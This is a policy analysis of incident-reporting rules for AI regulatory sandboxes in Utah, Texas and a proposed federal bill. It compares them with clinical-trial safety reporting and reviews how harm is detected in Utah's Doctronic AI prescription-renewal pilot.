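Utah used to have a general duty to report. Under the Utah Code's *Participation in Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory*, a firm had to "immediately report" any incident that resulted in consumer harm, a privacy breach or unauthorised use of data. The duty had no severity threshold, and it covered misuse of data, which the federal bill does not list. The same sentence provided that the firm could lose its place in the programme as a result, which probably discouraged prompt reporting.

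The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), which took effect on 6 May, rewrote the state's waiver law. The resulting chapter of the Utah Code contains no general duty to report incidents. Instead, each agreement must specify safeguards, any disclosures to consumers and "reporting requirements to comply with audits from the office". The AI office must also make rules on reporting, but the December 2024 version of the Utah Administrative Code provided only that firms "may be required to" submit the reports the office requests.

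The amendments also changed the programme's aims. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program* (2024) listed encouraging the "development" of AI in the state, which the current text replaces with "responsible deployment". Legislators made responsibility an official aim in the same year that they removed the incident clause from the statute.

Leaving the terms to each agreement has some merit. A firm cannot tell from the phrase "consumer harm" whether bruising counts, but an agreement for a prescription tool can specify wrong doses and hospital admissions. The office can also audit firms, end an agreement at any time for any reason, and immediately remove a firm that breaks the terms. The statute does not guarantee firms 30 days to correct a breach, though an agreement may include a similar period.

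The drawback is that the duty now depends on a negotiation, and the firm has an interest in mild terms. Two firms may count different events as harm, which makes their results hard to compare. An outsider has to read each agreement to find out what the state asked for. Audits only partly solve the problem. An auditor could find the double dose in the chatbot's records, but would need a hospital's records to find the bleed. The office's annual report to legislators must cover the programme's findings and outcomes, but the statute does not require it to list incidents.

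### Texas asks for a report every quarter

Texas created its sandbox through HB 149, a 2025 law that took effect on 1 January 2026. The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025) lets a firm test an AI system for up to 36 months without the usual state licence, and the Department of Information Resources may extend the test for good cause. The firm must send the department a quarterly report with performance metrics, updates on how the system mitigates risks, and feedback from consumers and other affected people who use the system.

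The firm would file eight reports over two years, compared with three under the federal bill, so the department would see a poorly performing system sooner. But no event triggers a separate report. If the chatbot caused the bleed in the first week of a quarter, the firm could wait almost three months to report, and even then it is unclear whether it would have to describe the case. One wrong dose among 2,500 renewals in the quarter would leave the accuracy figure at 99.96%. The bleed might appear under consumer feedback if the patient complained, but the cyclist's injury probably would not, because that category covers people who use the system.

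The penalties in the Texas law are weaker too. An advisory council or an agency can recommend removing a firm whose system poses an undue risk to the public, but the law sets no specific sanction for a missing or misleading report. State agencies may not punish a firm for violating a waived law during the test, and this protection does not depend on reporting, as it does in the federal bill. The department must keep trade secrets and "other sensitive information" confidential. Its annual report to the legislature covers the number of firms, the overall performance and impact of their systems, and recommendations for new laws, so a single serious injury could go unmentioned.

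| Clause | SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Utah, earlier law | Utah, since May 2026 | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Harm to a consumer's health and safety, economic damage, or an unfair or deceptive practice | Consumer harm, privacy breach or unauthorised data use | Left to each agreement | None |
| Start of the clock | When the incident occurs | Not stated | Left to each agreement | None for incidents |
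| Deadline | 72 hours | Immediately | Left to each agreement | Quarterly report |
| Recipient | White House science office and relevant agencies | State AI office | State AI office | Department of Information Resources |
| Publication | No duty to publish incidents; yearly report to Congress covers harm | None in the clause | Yearly report to a legislative committee covers outcomes | Yearly report to the legislature covers overall performance |
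| Sanction | Loss of protection from enforcement; revocation possible after 30 days | Possible removal | Immediate removal and ordinary penalties possible | None specific to reporting |

### Whether other AI laws fill the gap

Weak reporting rules in a waiver law would matter less if a general AI law also required reports of harm, since an exemption usually leaves other laws in force. Such general laws are rare outside the EU. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including the UK, India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. It did not cover the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions had no duty to report serious incidents, and France and Germany had only the duties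 that come from EU law.

The researchers judge a reporting duty by whether it names a recipient, a trigger, a period and a consequence. The SANDBOX Act would name all four, although its trigger is vague. Texas law specifies a recipient and an interval. Only three provisions in the study state both a period and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third is a Brazilian resolution on generative AI in the courts, which sets a 72-hour limit and provides for corrective orders.

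Reporting duties in other countries are partial. South Korea's binding AI law has no channel for reporting serious incidents. In separate guidelines, its financial regulator asks financial companies to report immediately any AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk, including one that has not happened yet. These guidelines are broader than the American clauses, but they are voluntary. Two Indian cybersecurity guidelines set the shortest reporting period, six hours. Japan's two provisions apply within government and its procurement, and one of the UK's is in a non-binding evaluation template. Singapore and Kenya have committed to reporting arrangements that do not operate yet.

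India also has proposals to separate reporting from punishment. Its AI guidelines propose a national incident database in which a report would carry no threat of a penalty, and a committee on AI in finance recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage early disclosure. Under the federal American bill, by contrast, a firm can be fined for reporting late.

According to Schwab and colleagues, the only binding reporting duty on private companies in force outside the EU applies to online intermediaries in India. A British or Singaporean exemption for AI tests would therefore need its own incident-reporting clause, unless an older law on medicines, finance or data covered the harm.

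### How to read 27 provisions and 78 absences

Of the 105 records on serious incident reporting in the study's database, 27 are provisions that impose or recommend a duty to report and 78 are "confirmed absences". Since the study covers only 20 jurisdictions, the team apparently logged an absence for each document that lacked a duty. The 101 documents include national strategies and criminal laws, which nobody would expect to contain such a duty. The figures therefore do not mean that a quarter of countries, or a quarter of AI laws, require reports.

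Five researchers conducted the search from 8 June to 30 July 2026, starting with policy inventories kept by the OECD and UNESCO. They then read official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' guidance, using the same search terms in every jurisdiction. They accepted only primary texts and treated a jurisdiction's search as complete once an outside expert had seen the results and identified nothing further. Where they could not finish a search, they recorded the coverage as uncertain instead of absent. For texts in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, they used AI-assisted translation with extra checks.

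The database's larger limits come from what the team chose to count. A document had to define general-purpose AI or a type of it, or address risks specific to it. A sandbox law for AI in general could therefore be left out even if it had a strict incident clause, and so could ordinary reporting rules for medical devices. The team also excluded duties to report near misses, because it counted only harm that had already happened.

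The count of 27 provisions is also generous because it includes three from a Brazilian bill that has not passed, and 19 of the 27 state no consequence for failing to report. The researchers coded what the texts require, not whether firms file reports or authorities act on them. A country with one well-used hospital reporting line could therefore look worse in this count than a country with several guidelines that nobody follows.

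## How clinical trials decide which harms are reported and how fast

Clinical trials also depend on exemptions. Companies normally may not supply unapproved drugs or devices to patients, but U.S. law allows this for research under an investigational new drug application (IND) or an investigational device exemption. In return, the people who run a trial must report harm under rules far more detailed than those in the Texas or Utah waiver laws. The trial rules specify who judges whether the product caused an injury and how to handle illnesses that would have happened anyway. The U.S. device rule dates from 1980, so regulators have had decades to see where such rules fail.

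### Who judges the harm

The investigator is the doctor in charge of a trial at one hospital or clinic, and the sponsor is the company or institution responsible for the whole trial. Investigators see harm first because they treat the patients. The EU's clinical trials regulation, in the chapter *Safety reporting in the context of a clinical trial*, requires them to record every adverse event unless the trial's written plan, called the protocol, says otherwise. An adverse event is any unfavourable medical occurrence in a patient, whether or not the treatment caused it. Investigators record events before anyone judges the cause because one doctor rarely sees enough patients to notice a pattern. A patient's fall at home may look like an accident to the investigator, but the sponsor may learn that patients at other hospitals have fallen too.

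The investigator then decides whether the event is serious. Under the U.S. rule for drug trials, set out in eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, a serious event results in death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, significant or lasting incapacity, or a birth defect. Doctors may also count an event that needed treatment to prevent one of these outcomes. Hospitals record most of these outcomes, so they are easier to check than the AI Act's undefined "serious harm". An event counts as serious if either the investigator or the sponsor considers it so.

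Investigators in the EU must tell the sponsor about a serious event within 24 hours of learning of it, unless the protocol exempts that event. In the United States, they must report a serious event "immediately", even if they do not think the drug caused the event. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes this to mean within about one calendar day, according to OncoDaily's *FDA Final Guidances on Clinical Trial Safety Reporting*.

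Investigators also give an opinion on whether the drug caused the event. In the United States, the sponsor makes the final decision. Under the FDA's draft guidance, *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2021), a sponsor that finds no evidence that the drug caused the event should not send an urgent report, even if the investigator blames the drug. In the European Union, *Safety Reporting* (2014), an annex to the EU regulation, forbids the sponsor to downgrade the investigator's opinion. If the two disagree, both opinions go into the report.

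The same injury can therefore be reportable in the EU but not in the United States. Ball, in *A Better Safety Reporting Process for Regulatory Authorities Worldwide*, explains that European regulators want to see every individual case because they worry that they or the sponsors might miss a signal. Ball prefers the American emphasis on pooled data and urges other regulators to adopt it. An advantage of the European approach is that a company cannot overrule the doctor who saw the patient. Under the AI Act, the firm judges the cause, at least at first, and does not need a second opinion from anyone closer to the harm.

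The American rule gives sponsors more help in judging whether a drug may have caused an event. A single case can be enough evidence if the event is uncommon and strongly associated with drugs, as some liver injuries are. One or a few cases may also be enough if the event, such as a ruptured tendon, is rare among the people in the trial. But if the event is common among them, the sponsor must check whether it occurs more often in people who took the drug than in a control group.

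### Expected and anticipated harms

Most serious events do not need an urgent report, because the event must also be unexpected. Sponsors check this against the investigator's brochure, which lists the drug's known and suspected effects. If the brochure mentions only hepatitis, the death of liver tissue is unexpected because it is more severe. Sponsors normally include listed reactions in periodic reports instead, but they must report a clinically important rise in a listed reaction's rate by the usual deadline for urgent reports.

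In its draft, the FDA calls events "anticipated" if patients would suffer them even without the drug, such as heart attacks in a trial of older people. An anticipated event is still legally "unexpected" if the brochure does not list it as an effect of the drug. A single heart attack in such a trial generally doesn't show that the drug caused it, so the sponsor has to compare how often heart attacks occur with and without the drug before it can suspect the drug.

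A sponsor could try to avoid urgent reports by listing every conceivable harm in the brochure before the trial starts. The EU annex prevents this by basing expectedness on events doctors have already observed with the drug, not on events predicted from its chemistry. The FDA's draft takes the same position. Even a reaction common to a class of drugs counts as unexpected until it occurs with the drug in the trial.

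The FDA's final guidance, published in December 2025, keeps the draft's three conditions for an urgent report on an individual reaction: the event is serious, it is unexpected, and there is evidence that the drug may have caused it (quoted in Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA finalizes safety reporting guidances for sponsors and investigators*).

Sponsors must also report findings from outside the trial. If an experiment on animals or cells suggests a significant risk to people, the American deadline applies even if nobody has been hurt. The closest equivalent in an AI sandbox is a test on old case files, but the AI Act does not expressly require findings from such a test to be reported. The American rule also states that a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused harm, an assurance missing from the federal SANDBOX Act.

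### The deadlines

| Trial | Report | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. drug | Investigator to sponsor | Any serious adverse event | Immediately, generally within a day |
| U.S. drug | Sponsor to FDA and all investigators | Serious, unexpected and possibly caused by the drug | 15 days; 7 days to the FDA if fatal or life-threatening |
| EU drug | Investigator to sponsor | Serious adverse event | 24 hours |
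| EU drug | Sponsor to the European Medicines Agency | Serious, unexpected and possibly caused by the drug | 15 days; 7 if fatal or life-threatening |
| U.S. device | Investigator to sponsor and ethics board | Unanticipated adverse device effect | 10 working days |
| U.S. device | Sponsor to FDA, ethics boards and investigators | The same effect, once evaluated | 10 working days |
| EU device | Investigator to sponsor | Serious event | 3 days |
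| EU device | Sponsor to national authorities | Serious event possibly caused by the device, or a fault that might have led to one | As short as 2 days |

The American and EU reporting periods are similar but start at different moments. In American drug trials, the 15 days start when the sponsor determines that the event qualifies, so a slow assessment delays the deadline, although the sponsor must review safety information promptly. The seven days for fatal and life-threatening reactions start when the sponsor first receives the information. EU law starts both periods when the sponsor becomes aware of the reaction. The annex defines day zero as the day the sponsor holds a minimum set of facts, including a coded patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect drug and a view on the cause. If the first report of a death is incomplete, the sponsor has eight more days to finish it.

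In clinical trials, the sponsor's deadline for reporting an event starts when the sponsor learns of it, whereas the 72 hours in the SANDBOX Act start with the event itself. The trial rules can use the later start because they also require a doctor to tell the sponsor within a day or so of learning of the event. Without a doctor who has to report, the sponsor might never learn of the event, and the deadline might never start.

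American sponsors must send urgent reports to the FDA and to every investigator using the drug. A doctor in Ohio can then learn of a liver injury in Texas and check other patients for early signs of it. In each report, sponsors must also discuss earlier reports of similar reactions, so the FDA does not have to find any connection alone.

The device rules matter more for AI, since regulators treat much medical software as a device. eCFR's *Reports* sets the American deadlines for reporting unanticipated adverse device effects. UCSF's *Amendments, Safety Reports & Annual Reports* defines such an effect as a serious effect on health or safety, a life-threatening problem or a death that the trial application did not identify "in nature, severity, or degree of incidence". The term also covers any other unanticipated serious problem that affects patients' rights, safety or welfare. The investigator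 and the sponsor each have ten working days to report, so together they can take four weeks, far longer than in a drug trial.

American device law also has an exemption with fewer requirements for studies of lower-risk devices. Sponsors of these studies need approval from an institutional review board (an ethics board) but not from the FDA. According to the eCFR, they must still report unanticipated effects during the study.

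The EU's device rules go furthest in requiring reports of near misses. According to MedDeviceGuide, sponsors must report device faults that might have led to a serious event, even if no patient was harmed. EU drug law has a broader reporting requirement. *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) gives sponsors 15 days to report any other unexpected event that changes the balance between a trial's benefits and risks.

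### Looking at the whole trial

In many trials neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. This "blinding" keeps their expectations from biasing the results, but it also makes it harder for the people best placed to notice harm to tell whether the drug is causing it. Sponsors therefore often appoint a data safety monitoring board, a committee of outside experts that sees the results for each group while the trial is running. The board recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The EU annex lets these boards see which treatment a patient received but keeps that information from the trial's managers and investigators.

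Early trials use a simpler form of the same idea. Under the protocol of *HORNBILL*, a trial of an eye treatment for people with diabetes, a safety committee meets after each group of patients receives a dose. It reviews their data and recommends whether the next group should start on the next dose, so an unexpected harm at one dose reaches only a few people. The committee later meets again when 10, 20 and 30 patients have completed a particular visit.

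Boards often use stopping rules, which are thresholds they agree on with the sponsor before the trial begins. Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If a drug has no effect and a board tests for a difference five times during the trial, each time at the conventional 5% significance level, it has about a 14% chance of finding one at least once. Statisticians therefore set stricter thresholds for the early checks. A board may still stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence than it would need to declare the drug a success, because wrongly stopping a trial and wrongly declaring success have different consequences.

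A stopping rule for the prescription chatbot could require a pause if two patients went to hospital after a wrong dose in the first 1,000 renewals. These numbers are invented. Setting a threshold in advance would keep the firm from explaining away each injury as it happened. The SANDBOX Act has no such threshold.

EU sponsors must also send the European Medicines Agency an annual safety report on each drug they are testing, based on combined, anonymised data. Ball describes an international version that covers trials anywhere in the world and compares the year's findings with what was known before. The FDA now accepts it in place of the annual report it otherwise requires. Pooling the data can reveal a rise in a common illness even when no single case looks suspicious.

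The public gets its information last. European Union law requires sponsors to submit a trial's results and a summary that laypeople can understand. In the United States, a 2007 law requires sponsors of many trials to post results in a public registry, including a table of serious adverse events with the number of patients at risk in each group. The number at risk measures exposure, which AI waiver laws mostly do not make public.

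### Five events from the prescription test

Suppose the state had required the firm behind the hypothetical prescription chatbot to follow U.S. clinical trial rules, with the chatbot as the product under test.

| Event | Drug rules | Device rules | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist corrects a doubled dose of blood thinner | No report | Probably no report | Whether a near miss is a "serious problem" |
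| A patient takes the doubled dose and bruises | Record it; no urgent report | Probably no report | Whether treatment prevented something worse |
| A patient bleeds internally and nearly dies | 7 days, if unexpected | 10 working days, if unanticipated | What "expected" refers to |
| A patient of 80 has a stroke after a correct renewal | Compare rates first | No report without evidence of a link | What to compare with |
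| A patient on the wrong sedative hits a cyclist | No clear duty to tell the FDA | Possibly 10 working days | Whether a bystander counts |

Whether the internal bleed counts as expected depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the drug's label, the bleed is expected, because bleeding is the best-known side effect of blood thinners, and the firm sends no urgent report. But the label describes what happens at the right dose, and the chatbot prescribed the wrong one. If the baseline is what people know about the chatbot, the bleed is unexpected, as nearly everything would be in the first months of a test. The second baseline makes more sense, because the chatbot is what the state agreed to try out.

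Even on that reading, the firm could argue under the device rule that the bleed was not unanticipated if its application had warned that "dosing errors may cause severe bleeding". Under the drug rules, an effect that was predicted but never observed still counts as unexpected. A supervisor who borrows from trial rules should therefore use the drug definition of "unexpected", even for software.

The EU's device regime is the best model for reporting near misses. Under it, a doubled dose that a pharmacist caught would probably count as a fault that might have led to a serious event. Under the American drug rules, the same error would not be reportable, because the FDA's draft excludes events in which the patient never took the drug. The EU's drug annex makes medication errors reportable on the same terms as adverse reactions, but a sponsor could argue that an error without a reaction does not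 meet those terms.

The stroke shows why trials use investigators and control groups. Nobody can tell from this one case whether the chatbot contributed. The patient was 80 and might have had a stroke anyway, and the chatbot renewed the right drug at the right dose. But the patient may have mentioned palpitations in the chat, which a clinician would have asked about. If strokes were more common among the chatbot's patients than among similar patients whose doctors approved each renewal, the firm would have reason to suspect its product.

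The cyclist is hard to fit into any of the drug definitions, which concern people who use the drug. The device definition may fit better, because its first part covers serious effects on health and does not specify whose. American investigators must also tell the ethics board about unanticipated problems that involve risks to participants "or others", so the board could learn of the collision even if the FDA did not.

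### How many urgent reports are useful

Detailed rules have not guaranteed useful reports. FDA officials led by Jonathan Jarow and Sean Khozin examined a random sample of 160 urgent reports that the agency's cancer office received in 2015. Only 22, or 14%, were informative, according to the abstract reproduced by cancer.fr (2016). The office had received an average of 17,686 such reports a year between 2006 and 2014. If the same share of those were informative, officials would have had to find about 2,400 useful reports among more than 17,000 each year.

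According to *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016), more than half of the 160 reports described expected events that the brochure already listed. Only 38 met all three conditions for an urgent report, so sponsors should not have sent the other 122. Of the 38, 16 described anticipated events, such as complications of the patients' own disease.

The FDA had already tried to solve this problem in 2010, when it rewrote the drug rule to discourage reports of harms with no reasonable link to the drug, but the number of reports per trial application rose slightly afterwards. The officials blamed differences between countries' rules, fear of liability, and unclear thresholds for pooled analysis. All three encourage companies to over-report. A company could be sued over a missing report but loses little by sending an unnecessary one, and if it runs trials on several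 continents, it may find it easiest to send every report to every regulator.

The agency took a long time to clarify the thresholds. The official notice of the final guidance, FDA's *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2025), lists drafts from 2021 and 2015 and earlier guidance from 2012. The final version revises the advice on pooled analysis so that fewer people need to learn who received the drug. The audit predates the final version by a decade, so it can't show whether the new guidance has reduced the number of reports.

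The 14% comes from a small sample in one office, and the FDA's own officials decided what counted as informative. Cancer trials may also produce an unusually high share of uninformative reports because their patients are often very ill for other reasons. But even if the share of informative reports were nearly twice as high, three in four would still be uninformative. An AI sandbox is unlikely to have this problem soon. Spain's began with twelve systems, few enough that a supervisor could read every report, including those on near misses. A national programme with thousands of tests would need the kind of filter that the FDA has struggled to build.

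### What is missing from published trials

Medical journals give readers too few reports of harm, even though regulators receive too many. Golder, Loke and colleagues (2016), in *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies*, combined 28 earlier evaluations that compared journal articles with unpublished material, such as company reports, regulators' files and registry entries. Among studies with matched published and unpublished versions, a median of 46% of the published versions contained information on adverse events, compared with 95% of the unpublished ones.

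Eleven of the evaluations counted the events themselves. The published versions left out between 43% and 100% of them, with a median of 64%. The missing events included serious ones. The reviewers found 24 comparisons of specific harms, such as deaths and suicides, and the unpublished documents contained more cases in 18 of them.

In most of the 20 pooled analyses that Golder and colleagues examined, adding unpublished data made the estimate of risk more precise without markedly changing its direction or statistical significance. They also warn that researchers may be more likely to publish a comparison of published and unpublished data when it reveals a large gap. A more important limit for AI tests is that the review left out prescribing errors, which are what the chatbot would produce, so its figures cover side effects but provide little information about mistakes.

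Other reviews have found similar results. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, cites a review of 133 articles from leading medical journals. Of these, 89% mentioned adverse events, but 27% gave no information on severe ones. The paper recommends reporting all events, including those that the treatment probably did not cause, because readers cannot otherwise check that judgement about the cause.

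Reporting seems to improve when a regulator is waiting for the results. *Serious Adverse Events Reporting in Phase III Randomized Clinical Trials* examined large trials of colorectal cancer treatments. Serious adverse events appeared in 45.5% of the reports on new drugs but in only 15.2% of the others. They also appeared in 57.6% of the reports on trials started by companies, compared with 20.7% for trials started by doctors. These two comparisons overlap, because new drugs made up a larger share of the companies' trials. Commercial interest evidently does not rule out good reporting where approval depends on safety data, though serious failures still occurred in the gene-therapy trials of the 1990s.

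### Whether trials of AI tools look for harm

Researchers who test AI tools on patients often do not plan to look for harm. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review from October 2026, found that only two of its eleven studies had planned structured monitoring of adverse events. Those two relied mainly on patient-reported side effects or standard questionnaires, which would not reliably catch software mistakes. Three studies mentioned errors or malfunctions, mostly in passing.

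The same review found no severe adverse events attributable to AI, but only three of the studies reported on harm in any form. None of them recorded how often clinicians agreed with the tool's advice or overrode it. The omission matters because a doctor who rejects a dangerous recommendation has witnessed a near miss, which the software could easily log.

*Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, also from October 2026, reached a similar result. Studies rarely planned for or measured false alarms, unwarranted reassurance, or clinicians' excessive trust in a machine, and the reviewers could draw no conclusion about safety. These harms are easy to miss because they do not look like side effects. For example, a patient whom a tool wrongly reassures may feel fine for months.

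Published trials of healthcare AI have often lacked information about errors and harms. MobiHealthNews' *Few randomized clinical trials have been conducted for healthcare machine learning tools* described a 2022 review in which no trial fully followed CONSORT-AI, the AI version of the CONSORT reporting checklist. One common reason was that trials did not analyse the system's errors. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* examined 35 trials and found that they consistently lacked information on how researchers would identify and analyse such errors. In *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Kale, Hogg and colleagues (2024) planned a wider review after preliminary searches found many trials that did not mention adverse events.

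Regulatory approval does not necessarily mean that safety results have been reported. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that manufacturers had reported no safety assessment results for 496 devices, or 72% of those it examined. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of 903 devices, found that recalls were more likely where information from clinical studies was missing. The missing information may not have caused the recalls, since a careless manufacturer might both skip the study and build a worse product.

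### Where the comparison with AI tests fails

Unlike a drug, software can change during a trial. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had received software updates. If the chatbot's developer replaced the underlying model halfway through the two years, an average error rate over all 20,000 renewals would describe neither version. If the new model made more errors, the old model's 10,000 renewals would lower the average and partly hide the increase.

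In device trials, an investigator who wants to depart from the plan generally needs the sponsor's permission first, and also needs approval from the FDA and the ethics board if the change could affect patients' safety. FDA's *IDE Reports* requires progress reports to summarise smaller changes. These rules work only if the firm knows about the change, and a firm that rents its model from another company may not know exactly when the model's behaviour shifted.

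People who design trials also assume that those at risk are patients who have agreed to take part. The cyclist had no consent form, no trial doctor and no reason to connect the collision with a chatbot. Ethics boards consider risks to people outside the trial, but they depend on an investigator to report them, and a different hospital would record the cyclist's injuries as a traffic accident.

A more fundamental gap is the lack of a comparison group. Firms in waiver programmes usually offer the product to everyone who signs up, so nobody knows what would have happened to the same people without it. The American drug rule allows comparison with past patients, and a state could compare the error rate of a chatbot that renews prescriptions with that of clinicians who renew them. It would first have to measure the clinicians' rate, using the same definition of an error and the same effort to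 find one. If the state checked every chatbot renewal but relied on complaints to count clinicians' mistakes, the chatbot would look dangerous even if it were safer.

"Expected" has no agreed meaning for harms from AI systems. In drug trials, the investigator's brochure lists expected reactions based on laboratory work and earlier trials, and regulators can challenge the list. No comparable document exists for a prescription chatbot, and a list based on one version might not suit the next. A supervisor could reasonably drop the distinction between expected and unexpected events and require firms to report every serious event during a short test, since there would be few reports.

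Even under that simpler rule, the chatbot test would have no investigator. In a clinical trial, the investigator is a doctor who examines the patients, asks how they have been, and is legally required to tell the sponsor within a day if one of them is in hospital. The chatbot's patients have a pharmacist, who sees only the prescription, and an emergency doctor, who would treat a bleed but has probably never heard of the test.

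## How harm is noticed in health AI pilots

Utah's health pilots have no trial doctor to notice harm, so they rely on other ways to detect it. Physicians review the AI system's decisions before or after they take effect, patients and pharmacists can raise concerns, and the state has proposed regular visits for patients on riskier drugs. A supervisor could also search hospital and pharmacy records for patients who fell ill after using the system.

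| Method | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Physician review before the decision takes effect | A wrong drug or dose, or a dangerous combination visible in the file | Facts that nobody collected, and anything that happens later |
| Audit of a sample afterwards | Errors that the system makes often | Rare errors, and harm done before the audit |
| Complaints | Problems that patients notice and connect with the system | Slow or silent harm, patients too ill to complain, bystanders |
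| Scheduled follow-up | Side effects and gradual decline | Patients who do not come back |
| Linkage to hospital and pharmacy records | Admissions, deaths and abandoned medicines | Mild harm, and care outside the linked records |

### What Utah waived for Doctronic

Doctronic's system renews licensed clinicians' prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The system also looks up the patient's prescriptions in Surescripts, a source of pharmacy dispensing records. It passes complicated cases to a physician, and it may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

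The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the final contract, despite its title. The parties signed it in October 2025, and the service went live in January 2026. The state's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for practising without a licence, or against a physician merely for being the named prescriber on prescriptions the AI renews, but patients can still sue.

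The contract also frees the AI system from the telehealth duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Doctronic promised to log every decision for later review, so the firm should be able to reconstruct a case. But an emergency doctor treating one of the firm's patients for a bleed might have no record of the case beyond the pill bottle.

Each month, Doctronic must tell the office how many renewals the system approved and refused and how often physicians agreed with it. The monthly report also covers complaints, observations by the firm's physicians, and a random sample of redacted excerpts. Separately, the firm must report any "adverse health outcome resulting from a renewal" of which it "becomes aware". This clause covers outcomes of any severity, so a few days of bruising from a doubled blood thinner would count. But it sets no deadline for reporting and does not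 require the firm to look for bad outcomes. A final report, due within 30 days of the end of the agreement, must describe any harm to users.

If Doctronic fails to meet an obligation, the office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement ends if the plan is inadequate. The agreement also lists benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the system, how often patients or pharmacists ask for a human, how quickly renewals go through and how satisfied patients are. None of these benchmarks measures how many patients became ill. Doctronic did promise an annual review of clinical outcomes, but the agreement ran for only a year unless the state extended it.

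### Review before the pharmacy gets the prescription

The pilot began with the strictest form of checking, in which a licensed physician had to review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. The physician can stop a wrong dose before the patient takes it, and the correction leaves a record of the near miss.

The state has since applied the threshold to each group of medicines separately. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a group now leaves the first phase after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval. Under the old rule, Doctronic could have reached 250 mostly with blood pressure tablets and then renewed blood thinners without prior review. If the groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, physicians will now check at least 2,250 renewals in advance.

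In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Reviewing physicians accepted 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results.

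Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second physician then reviewed the cases the first had questioned. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This procedure can only raise the score, because the second physician doesn't review renewals the first approved. If the first physician wrongly approved a renewal, it still counts as agreement.

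Neither physician was satisfied with the remaining 3% of recommended renewals, or about 2% of all cases. This is the closest the published results come to a count of near misses, although a physician who wants a blood test has not necessarily caught a dangerous error. Neither article gives the number of cases, so readers cannot tell how many patients the 3% represents. Fierce Healthcare warns that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

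After about three months, the state gave a first account of how severe these disagreements were. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reports that Doctronic rated them on a published scale of medical risk and none ranked above "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

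A more basic weakness of physician review is that the reviewers judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. A higher agreement rate would not fix this. Suppose a patient's kidneys have deteriorated since the last prescription, so that last year's dose is now too high, but the patient does not know and the pharmacy record does not show it. The AI approves the renewal, the physician reads the same file and agrees, and the renewal is counted as a success.

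The office acknowledged this problem in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) on the pilot. Pharmacy records do not reliably show laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug, all of which a full health record can contain. The office also noted that this information matters most in managing chronic disease, which is the care Doctronic's patients need. The American College of Physicians, a professional body for internists, objected that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe for independent use. It added that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition.

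The office still decided not to require access to full records. It preferred that Doctronic recommend that patients either share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and that it note the reason when a patient declines. The office argued that many ordinary renewals are also made with little information, since covering clinicians often approve them from a queue and Utah pharmacists may issue some emergency refills based on dispensing history alone. The most sensitive drugs were already excluded, and a strict requirement could shut out patients without a regular doctor.

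This is a reasonable argument for letting the pilot continue, because it compares the AI with the care patients actually receive. It gives less reason to think that anyone will notice harm. A pharmacist who hands over an emergency refill at least sees the patient, and the office itself said that a text-based AI does not reproduce that contact.

### Audits after the patient has the drug

In the second phase, prescriptions go straight to the pharmacy and physicians review them afterwards. The signed agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare describes this phase as a check of 10% of cases, which would be closer to the agreement's third phase. A complete review can find a rare error that a 10% sample would probably miss.

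Even a complete review comes too late for some patients. The agreement does not say how soon physicians must do the review, although officials have told the state's medical board that it would happen "soon after" the prescription goes out. A patient who picks up the wrong dose the same afternoon may have taken several tablets before anyone reads the file. The review can still limit the harm if somebody calls the patient.

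From the third phase, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month and analyse the referred cases every quarter. Suppose the invented prescription chatbot makes a dangerous error once in every 1,000 renewals, or 20 times in 20,000. Reviewing a random 5% sample would catch one error on average, with a 36% chance of missing all 20. With a 10% sample, that chance falls to 12%. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample.

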